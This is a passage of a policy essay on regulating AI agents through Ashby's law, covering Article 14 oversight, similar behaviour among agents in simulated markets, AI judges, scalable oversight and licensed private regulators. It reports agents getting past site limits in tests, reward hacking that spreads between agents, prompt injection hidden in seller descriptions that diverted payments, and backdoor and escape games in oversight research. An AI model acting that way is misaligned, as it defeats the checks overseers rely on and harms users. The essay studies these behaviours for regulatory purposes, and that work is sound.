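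The Commission is using its powers over general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2026, rather than Article 14. Its oversight here is error-controlled regulation, since it learned of the break-ins from the companies that had caused them. The Commission's questions became public about three months after the first disclosure. Through this process, the Commission can punish a company and change how the company tests its models, but it cannot interrupt an agent.

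### The case for Article 14

The best defence of Article 14 is that it lets companies build oversight into a system, so people don't have to watch everything. The Act's explanatory recital on oversight, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, calls where appropriate for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Suppose an agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list, and no more than €500 a day. This limits the loss whether the agent has made a mistake, read a malicious web page or run into a software fault. The person who sets the limit needs to know how much the company can afford to lose, but does not need to predict the cause. People regulated futures trading in the same way when they set the conditions for a five-second pause in advance.

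Anthropic adopted this approach after the break-ins. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that looks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who then handles a few alarms instead of millions of records. It would have suited the summer's break-ins better than the false murder tip, since a model with permission to use the web can fill in a form without escaping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This prevents both false tips and break-ins but makes the tests less realistic.

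There is also some evidence that people, without being told to, move towards stepping in only when something goes wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it work without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems. But these users wanted the work done well, and employees who supervise a system on someone else's behalf may be less attentive.

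Companies can also vary how much they let agents do alone. Telukunta and colleagues suggest requiring approval in advance only for actions with serious consequences. For the rest, a company would set an error budget, give its agents more freedom while they stay well within it, and take freedom away as they use it up. The budget has to reflect the size of the fleet, because the thousand agents in the earlier example could make 8,640 bad decisions a day and still meet a target of 99.9 per cent correct decisions. Like other kinds of error control, the budget does not protect against a single disastrous mistake.

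Built-in limits also have weaknesses. Somebody has to express the harm in terms a machine can check, which is easy for a payment and hard for an unfair rejection of a job applicant. Some systems also cannot halt safely. Stopping a recruitment program merely delays a decision, but stopping a ventilator could be fatal unless something else takes over. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse, because they give people false confidence in systems that nobody can really oversee.

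Handling exceptions also takes the skill and attention that people tend to lose when a machine does the routine work. Airlines deal with this by making pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Telukunta and colleagues propose similar quarterly drills for AI agents, in which staff are timed as they override or shut down a system. Article 14 does not require such drills, but they would show whether the people assigned to oversee a system can stop it in time.

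## Markets of AI agents: how varied their behaviour is

Article 14 deals with one AI system at a time, but a market regulator would face agents from many companies that trade with one another. If n agents each choose independently among k options, their choices can combine in kⁿ ways. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a market in which 50 AI agents each picked one of 20 haulage firms to carry a load. In theory, that allows 20⁵⁰ combinations, or about 216 bits, and no official could prepare a separate response to each.

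This count is right only if every firm is equally likely to be chosen, but agents built on OpenAI's GPT sent 34 to 38 of the 50 requests to the same firm on the first day. If each agent picks the favourite 72 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random among the other 19, its choice carries about 2 bits instead of 4.3, and all 50 choices carry about 102. Most of those bits specify which of the less popular firms gets an occasional load, and that hardly matters to a regulator.

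Similarity between agents is therefore a constraint in Ashby's sense. How much it helps a regulator depends on how similar the agents are and what they do when they all act the same way.

### How alike language models are

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Two people gave the same answer 14 per cent of the time, as if choosing among about seven equally likely answers. Two runs of the same model agreed 58 per cent of the time, as if choosing among fewer than two equally likely answers. Two different models agreed 36 per cent of the time.

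Similar agents could still behave differently if they had a reason to. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all use the same algorithm to find promising compounds. They would not all pursue the top one, because only one company can patent it. But language models seem to be poor at this. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded participants for giving different answers from their partners, pairs of people gave the same answer 4 per cent of the time, pairs of different models 8 per cent, and pairs of copies of the same model 27 per cent. The models' written reasoning often included the correct strategy of picking something obscure, but copies often picked the same obscure thing. Telling them to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random reduced agreement between copies to 12 per cent, so better instructions can restore some of the variety.

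Instructions also affect how varied models' open-ended writing is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models produce strikingly similar text. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that much of the similarity arises because the texts answer the same prompt, and that changing the prompt reliably makes them more diverse. They found that some similarity remained and did not settle how serious it is.

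The evidence on shared mistakes is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

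Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the effective number is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine models from seven companies, the correlation φ was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

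Mixing models from different developers does not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that mixing them lowered the correlation between two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models' internal states. Two inaccurate models will often be wrong about the same claims even if their errors are unrelated.

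Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had picked interviewees at random. Some of those excluded were presumably weak candidates whom any firm would reject, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other firms to try.

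### Agents that buy and sell

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. An agent can take only five actions: search, send a message, make an offer, pay, and collect replies. In one version, customers want particular Mexican dishes and amenities such as live music, and their agents have to find the cheapest restaurant that offers them all.

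When a search tool gave each agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search tool, showing 100 results instead of three reduced customers' total benefit by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever the third, so businesses gained more from replying quickly than from offering better food or lower prices.

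A regulator could summarise the behaviour of hundreds of these agents in one rule: the first offer usually wins. The platform might remove the advantage of speed by releasing all the offers at once, without examining any of them. But shared habits also help dishonest sellers. Some businesses hid false instructions to customers' agents in their descriptions. Agents based on GPT-4o and two small open models often sent these businesses all the payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost never deceived. One such trick could therefore deceive the agent of every customer who uses a vulnerable model.

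In the freight market, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models all favoured the same firm on the first day. At the average load of 16 tons, 38 requests come to about 600 tons, but no firm could carry more than 70 tons a day. The market partly corrected itself over the 30 simulated days, because the favourite's price rose and agents tried cheaper newcomers. Ezaki and colleagues also tested changes to the platform. Showing how much capacity each firm had left reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains, and it did not require anyone to understand how the agents chose. Shuffling the list, showing which firms were popular and mixing models from the three companies had no clear effect.

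### When cheating spreads

Agents in the same company often share files and messages, which gives them another way to become alike. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the test and told agents to report the problem if they could not finish the task properly.

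When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic system labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who could see an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who could see only honest work. Agents needed little encouragement to cheat without a teammate's example. When 68 agents working alone read a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated.

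An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Over four rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

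Most of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results show how cheating spreads but are weak evidence of how often it would start in a real company.

They still pose a problem for a regulator who plans to test agents one at a time, because the rate of cheating rose from 7 per cent when agents were alone to 94 per cent when they were among other agents. A search for copied code would have found nothing in the first experiment, since every agent that cheated wrote its own. But one response may be enough for many cheats. Vaid recommends accepting code only if it also passes hidden tests, which should catch most such cheats however the agent wrote them.

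### Fewer patterns but larger swings

Similarity can make agents both easier to predict and more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 agents manage shares for customers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of selling on any day. The market can absorb 200 sales a day without trouble. The agents may decide independently, run on four models with 250 identical agents each, or all run on one model.

| How the agents decide | Possible patterns | Bits per day | Days with over 200 sales | Days when all 1,000 sell |
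|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 469 | Practically none | Practically none |
| Four models | 16 | 1.9 | 34 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One model | 2 | 0.5 | 10 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

The average is 100 sales a day in every case. Independent agents have by far the most variety, but they need the least regulation because the number that sell stays close to 100 almost every day. When all the agents use one model, there are only two patterns, and a trading halt deals with the bad one, but the regulator has to be ready for 1,000 sales at once. Similarity between agents reduces the number of different responses a regulator needs but increases the size of the disturbance each response must handle. The multi-scale law measures this difference in size, which a plain count of bits leaves out.

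By Kohli's formula, the four-model market is equivalent to 4 independent agents, since the average correlation between two of its agents is about 0.25. Whether it is safer than the one-model market depends on how many sales the market can absorb. If the limit is 200, the four-model market exceeds it more than three times as often as the one-model market, though usually with only 250 sales. If the limit is 300, it would exceed it on about 5 days in 100, half as often as the one-model market. A regulator who wants to encourage diversity should first find out how many sales the market can absorb.

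With only four models, a regulator could learn a lot by testing one copy of each. But each copy would need the same instructions and data as the real agents, and Vaid's results suggest that the test would also have to include the other agents.

### Where new variety could come from

The agents in these experiments had a short list of possible actions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, considers agents with much vaguer instructions, such as to make a million dollars from an online shop. Such an agent might commission market research, sign contracts with suppliers or look for gaps in consumer law. In Ashby's game, D would be adding rows to the table while R was still learning to respond to the existing ones.

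Hadfield and Koh also list strategies that only software can use. Agents might read each other's source code before agreeing to cooperate, which would let them make commitments that people can't. They might choose not to remember something in order to bargain better, or change their own goals. Contracts between agents would add many more possibilities. Twenty agents form only 190 pairs but more than a million groups of two or more, any of which could make an agreement.

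New kinds of firm may appear as well. Firms stay limited in size partly because people are costly to coordinate, and agents may be much cheaper to coordinate. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that operate in many industries. Regulators would have fewer firms to supervise, but a fault in one firm could affect several industries whose regulators rarely talk to each other.

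In a more extreme model, by Ely and Szentes, machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot reliably tell ordinary machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. This is a theoretical result about how prices can fail, not a forecast, but it suggests that being able to identify machines could be very important.

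Some designers want agents to be harder to trace to a person. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that have identities independent of any human operator, hold their own cryptocurrency and sign binding agreements. These agents could trade with strangers without an intermediary, but a regulator would have nobody obvious to hold responsible.

Cryptocurrency markets already offer some evidence that new traders are entering. *AIDA* (2026) reports that the number of addresses used for arbitrage (profiting from price differences) quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, while AI was making trading software cheaper to write. Many of the newcomers seem to depend on the same AI suppliers. During hours when OpenAI's services were down, operators created about a quarter fewer new contracts on one blockchain (plausible range 1 to 41 per cent), although programs already in use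 kept trading.

### How far the experiments apply

Outside such markets, agents that make deals by themselves still seem to handle very little of the economy. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded real goods on behalf of employees at the company's San Francisco office. They completed 186 deals in a week, worth just over $4,000 in total, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Commercial agents that automatically find hauliers first appeared only in 2026. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that in mid-2025 users still had to enter their own card details for every purchase an agent made. Half of all financial firms say in surveys that they use agents, but these surveys don't count the decisions that agents make without approval, and there seems to be no good measure of those.

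The experiments probably exaggerate how alike agents would be in practice, because researchers give them nearly identical instructions, while real companies would add their own data and goals. But Ballestero and colleagues gave models the personal characteristics of real people, and this did not help different models avoid each other's answers. The markets were also simpler than real ones. In Magentic Marketplace, neither customers nor businesses learned from earlier deals, so cheating could not damage a restaurant's reputation.

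Many of the models are already out of date, so the exact percentages and the rankings of companies may not hold for newer ones. The tendency of copies to behave alike is more likely to hold, since it appeared in tasks as different as naming colours and hiring lorries. Shared errors may even increase as models improve, if the more accurate ones continue to have more errors in common.

### Limiting variety at the source

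Governments and platforms could restrict what agents are able to do, instead of matching whatever agents do. Hadfield proposes registering agents much as companies are registered. A company has to name someone who will accept legal papers, so people with a claim against it do not have to track down its shareholders. An agent's registration would identify the person or company responsible for it. Anyone dealing with the agent would be legally required to check the registration, just as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country.

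A regulator could then stop tracing the owner behind each transaction and checking whether banned agents were still trading, because other traders would have to refuse them. Revoking a registration would be a blanket response, since it stops the agent whatever it did wrong. It would not reach unregistered agents that trade only with each other. It is also hard to decide who should pay when an agent does something its owner could not have foreseen. One answer is to make agents legal persons with their own assets, which a court could seize.

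Hadfield would also register the most advanced models and require business customers to check that a model's registration is valid. In the example of the 1,000 share-trading agents, suspending one of the four models would stop 250 agents at once. That would contain a fault they share, but it would also remove a quarter of the traders.

Standard protocols limit variety in how agents communicate. As Bansal and colleagues describe, Google has published one protocol for messages between agents and another for payments, which uses digitally signed "mandates" to authorise what an agent may spend. If everyone used the same formats, a regulator could ignore the differences between companies' systems and check all payments with one program. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may have to use only approved protocols or platforms. If a platform supports only a few kinds of contract, the regulator does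 not need to consider any others there. However, a flaw in a standard would affect everyone who uses it.

Another option is to keep some agent markets separate from the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues for designing "steerable agent markets" deliberately, before they develop on their own. Agents might, for instance, trade computing time for credits that nobody can exchange for money. A regulator could leave trades inside such a market alone and watch only what enters and leaves it. However, stricter separation makes the market less useful, because agents without real money can't buy people ordinary goods such as groceries.

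Transaction limits work even if the regulator doesn't know how alike the agents are. If each of 1,000 agents can spend at most €500 a day, together they cannot spend more than €500,000 a day, whether they act independently or all make the same mistake. But an owner could get round the limit by launching another thousand copies. The limit therefore has to apply to all of an owner's agents as a group, and enforcing it requires a register of who owns each agent.

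## AI systems as overseers and licensed private regulators

Spending limits and registers reduce what a regulator has to watch, but someone still has to check what agents do within the limits. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel argues that people are too slow to do this. Chandel's team ran a system that sent two million messages a second in 47 markets, while every new algorithm waited weeks for legal review. Chandel concludes that "governance must move at machine speed too". A reader objected that this was like letting companies write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would write the rules and AI would only carry them out.

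A separate AI overseer would partly answer the reader's objection. But its speed is useful only if it can tell good work from bad, and researchers have begun to measure that ability.

### What an AI judge needs to see

Companies often use one language model, called a *judge*, to check the output of another. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, treated such a judge as a regulator in Ashby's sense and varied the information it was given. A *blind* judge received the output and, in some tests, the question. An *informed* judge also received whatever the output had to conform to, such as a source document or the user's instructions. Both judges used the same model and otherwise identical prompts.

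In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant found three passages on the subject and answered that they did not give the cost. The blind judge checked this answer three times and found nothing wrong. When the judge was given the passages, it caught the mistake, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The cleanest comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Judges were scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flagged and the share of supported claims they let through, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Three judges scored between 56.5 and 58.7 per cent blind (without the document) and between 77.5 and 79.5 per cent with it. Adding the document raised the score by about 20 points, while changing the judge moved the blind score by only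 about 2, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

A better judge helps so little because no amount of processing can add information that the input lacks, a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. If two situations require different verdicts but look the same to the judge, it will be wrong in one of them. A judge can still guess from general knowledge, and three judges are too few to rule out that a much stronger model would guess well.

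The judge can check claims using only part of the source. When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 per cent of the text, it found 98 per cent as many errors as with the whole source, but raised about a tenth more false alarms. This fits the weak reading of the good regulator theorem.

A document from a different question raised false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9, while the right document lowered them to 7.5. When the judge was checking news summaries against the original article, even adding a good human-written summary lowered balanced accuracy from 77 to 62 per cent. The judge seems to have rejected true sentences because they were missing from that summary. On questions with a single right answer, adding that answer helped.

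### Acting on the judge's reports

Kumar and colleagues then let the system revise its work in response to the judge's reports. A program or an answer key scored most of the revisions, because a second AI judge might have shared the first one's faults. The main test had 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 constraints such as a word limit or a required keyword. The other two tests used factual questions and arithmetic problems.

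| Feedback | Constraints met | Questions right | Arithmetic right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told to revise, no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True verdict from the scorer | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the main test, the blind judge's reports led the system to fix 90 constraints and break 331. Without any report, it fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller run that repeated the process, the share of constraints met fell from 85 per cent to 73, then 71, then 68.

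The blind judge in the main test was severely handicapped because it could not see the user's request at all. But in a further run the judge saw the request but not the constraints, and the share still fell by 8 points. A company would create the same problem by showing its overseer a customer's message but not the company's own policy.

The informed judge in the table helped little. In the main test it was hardly better than no report. In arithmetic it made the results slightly worse than before revision, though it did much less damage than telling the system to revise without a report. When Kumar and colleagues replaced it with a model from another company, informed feedback improved all three results by 6 to 16 points, while blind feedback again lowered all three. Access to the right material therefore seems necessary, but some judges use it poorly.

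Kumar and colleagues also varied how much the judge could report. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The judge gave most responses a 5, so its scores carried only 1.56 bits. These scores raised the share of constraints met by 3.6 points. Written comments raised it by 5.9 points, which was no more than the system gained from revising without a report. The judge's list of the constraints it thought had failed raised the share by only 1.3 points, while the scoring program's list of those that had failed raised it by 7.4.

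More bits did not reliably bring more improvement. The program's list was the most useful, although it drew on fewer distinct messages than the judge's list. The main difference was accuracy. The judge's list wrongly marked as broken about 60 per cent of the constraints that the response had met, compared with about 1 per cent for the program's list. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Ashby's limit on channel capacity is "necessary but far from sufficient". The entropy form of Ashby's law suggests that this is because false reports add variety that is as useless as tossing a coin.

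This explanation came after the results, which Ashby's theory predicted poorly. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before the experiments and tested 81 of them. Of those, 32 met the standard they had set, and most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. The theory was more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting the size of the effects.

### Weak overseers and strong systems

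The systems in those experiments made mistakes but were not trying to deceive anyone. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied overseers whose opponents were trying to beat them. Language models played four games, each with an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for harmful behaviour hidden in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

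They measured skill with *Elo ratings*, the system used in chess. If the Guard has a rating of E_G and Houdini a rating of E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points above its opponent should win ten games out of eleven. Each model had one rating as Guard and another as Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

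If both roles were equally easy and skill rose in step with general ability, a Guard would win 50 per cent of games against an equal. It would win 24 per cent against an opponent 200 points stronger, 9 per cent at 400 points and 1 per cent at 800.

The actual games differed in how much general ability helped each role. In Debate, better models were better judges but hardly better debaters, which favours oversight as AI improves. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than Guards because better attackers made hidden changes that worked more often. The changes that worked were no harder to detect.

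Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the overseer 13.5 per cent of the time in Mafia, 51.7 per cent in Debate, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The chances generally fell further as the gap grew. Debate's higher figure is barely above the 50 per cent that a judge would get by tossing a coin.

The estimates are also extrapolations, since the strongest and weakest models that Engels and colleagues tested were only about 275 points apart. They ran the experiments in early 2025, mostly with models released in 2024 or earlier, and the models attacked only because they were instructed to. How success varies between games is therefore more informative than the percentages.

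### What a chain of overseers adds

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

If the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and skill in both roles rises at the same rate as general ability, the formula gives these chances of success.

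| Steps in the chain | Guard has a 400-point advantage against an equal | Guard has no advantage against an equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain of four steps is much better than one when the task favours the Guard, but otherwise every extra step makes success less likely. Making the task easier for the overseer therefore comes before adding steps. In this example, a 400-point advantage raises the chance of success with one step from 1 to 9 per cent, and more steps help only once the overseer has that advantage.

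The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that any system passing its check can be trusted to check the next. An overseer may also approve mistakes that it would have made itself. Even a good chain becomes risky if people rely on it repeatedly. If each new system has a 10 per cent chance of getting past its overseers, after seven systems it is more likely than not that at least one has done so.

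### Later tests of debate

Newer experiments show more clearly when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed solutions to programming or logic problems and argued for them. A critic using the same model could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct.

Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single round of criticism gave almost all the benefit.

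Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test both conditions before relying on an AI judge. The results also revise Engels and colleagues' account in one respect, since a wide gap in ability can help a weak judge if the stronger model uses some of its ability to produce criticism that the judge can check.

People may gain more from debate than weak AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one side instead.

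Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be chance. Human judges' accuracy of 57.6 per cent is a real improvement but not far above guessing. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. An institution that replaced its human judges with cheaper AI ones could therefore lose some of the benefit of debate. Carro and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained to debate in front of a weaker AI judge learned to exploit it.

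### What people still have to do

Ashby thought that regulation could not begin until someone had decided "what is important and what is wanted". An AI overseer that chooses its own standard can look good without being useful. It can avoid false accusations by reporting almost nothing, or catch every error by rejecting everything. One automatic checker that Kumar and colleagues tested without giving it the source found every error by calling every claim unsupported. Telling a judge the goal is not always enough. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge whether a response met every constraint, instead of whether it was good, its false alarms fell from 55 to 41 per cent, but the revised responses were no better.

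People also have to decide what the overseer sees. They have to connect it to the company's policies, the sources an agent used and the records of the agent's actions, and notice when something is missing. Anthropic's first search for break-ins failed in this way when it missed a set of test runs.

Finally, people have to test whether the overseer works, which they can do by checking a random sample of the actions it approved. If 300 approved actions are all harmless, people can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the approved actions are harmful. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 are harmful, they would have to check about 30,000, which takes 500 hours at a minute each. For rare failures, people need another method, such as planting known errors and counting how many the overseer catches, though planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

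These jobs take much less human capacity than checking every action, but somebody has to do them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because the organisation may leave that capacity unused to save money or through negligence. Better AI overseers will not help if companies have no reason to use them properly.

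### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private firms that would compete to regulate AI companies. Hadfield argues that governments cannot write detailed rules for AI because most of the knowledge is inside the companies that build it. Governments have responded by leaving the details to industry, so private companies also decide how much risk the public should accept.

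In a *regulatory market*, the government would decide that question by setting outcomes. It might require self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, or forbid an AI model from making it easier to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed firms, called regulatory service providers, would turn these outcomes into technical requirements and tests. Every AI company covered by the scheme would have to choose a provider and meet its requirements, or pay a penalty. The government would check whether the providers achieved the outcomes and suspend or cancel the licences of those that didn't.

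The closest existing example is FINRA, a private body that regulates American securities brokers. It writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. But FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC approves its rules instead of measuring its results. Hadfield wants competition because it would attract investment in better ways to test and monitor AI, including AI that regulates other AI.

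Licensing private regulators would be amplification of the kind Ashby described. The government would supervise fewer firms and could require them to share data as a condition of their licences.

The providers would need access as well as expertise. Someone who tests a chatbot only by sending it questions cannot tell which filters are operating behind it, or whether the company has changed the model since the test. A provider limited to such tests could not properly judge the system it regulates, so the law would have to let providers inspect AI companies' internal systems.

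### The bills in California and Congress

California has gone furthest towards such a system. In February 2025 Jerry McNerney, a state senator, introduced SB 813, a bill under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, according to McNerney's office. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the incentive was immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a certified system. Hadfield and Clark would instead penalise companies that stay out. Immunity also makes regulation harder, because lawsuits are one way for the public to find out that a certified system has failed.

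Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the voluntary design but urged caution about who would certify that companies were making a genuine effort. According to a California Legislature analysis, a later version of the bill would have created a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations".

The final version of SB 813 directs the state to set up a framework for approving such organisations, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

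Under SB 813, the organisations assess whether AI systems comply with state law. This is closer to auditing than to a regulatory market, in which private providers would also write the requirements. The law has no track record yet. Newsom did not publish a plan for carrying out the state's new AI laws until November. Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813, said the plan reflected many of its recommendations.

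Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Fathom called it the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification of AI. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the newly elected members take over in January 2027.

### Capture, leniency and the rating agencies

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms. Accounting firms depend on fees from the companies they check, and so would the providers in a regulatory market. These providers might come to serve the industry instead of the public, which economists call *regulatory capture*. Hadfield replies that public regulators have the same problem, since politicians need campaign money and officials may hope for jobs in the industry. Providers with their own income could also afford more experts,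 which would make them harder to mislead. Hadfield thinks capture of these providers is probably no more likely than capture of public regulators, and may be less likely.

Competition creates a further danger, because AI companies could choose the least demanding provider. Hadfield accepts that providers would try to be cheap and undemanding, and sees this as a benefit so long as they achieve the required outcomes. A provider that failed would lose its licence and all its customers. This threat is believable if there are several providers, because the government can close one without leaving the industry unregulated.

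Credit rating agencies show how such a system can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage-backed securities and could switch to another agency if they disliked the rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

Defenders of regulatory markets can answer that nobody had licensed the credit rating agencies on condition that their ratings proved accurate. That is a real difference, but such a condition would have helped only if the government had noticed the inaccurate ratings in time. House prices had been rising for years, so bad ratings did little visible harm until the crisis. The three main agencies also made similar mistakes, and the government could not have closed them all.

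The same could happen with AI disasters. Suppose the customers of a strict provider have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and those of a lenient provider have a 5 per cent chance. The chance of going ten years without a disaster is 90 per cent for the strict provider and still 60 per cent for the lenient one. For most of that time, the government might see two clean records while the lenient provider took customers from the strict one.

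Hadfield writes that the whole system depends on the government's ability to regulate the providers. For outcomes that are frequent and easy to count, such as car accidents, a government could plausibly do this with ordinary statistics. For rare disasters, it would have to judge the providers' methods before anything went wrong, which requires much of the technical knowledge it was trying to get from them.

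## The argument that humans cannot regulate AI more capable than themselves

A government that licenses private regulators still has to judge those regulators, and the regulators have to judge the AI. Some writers, often citing Ashby's law, argue that any such chain of oversight will fail once AI systems are far more capable than the people at the top of it.

The fullest statement comes from Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws on results from thirteen fields, including control theory, to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Participants in online forums on AI safety have made a shorter argument, which treats advanced AI as the disturbance and humanity as the regulator. Combined, the two run as follows:

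1. An AI system more capable than people can act in more ways than they can predict.
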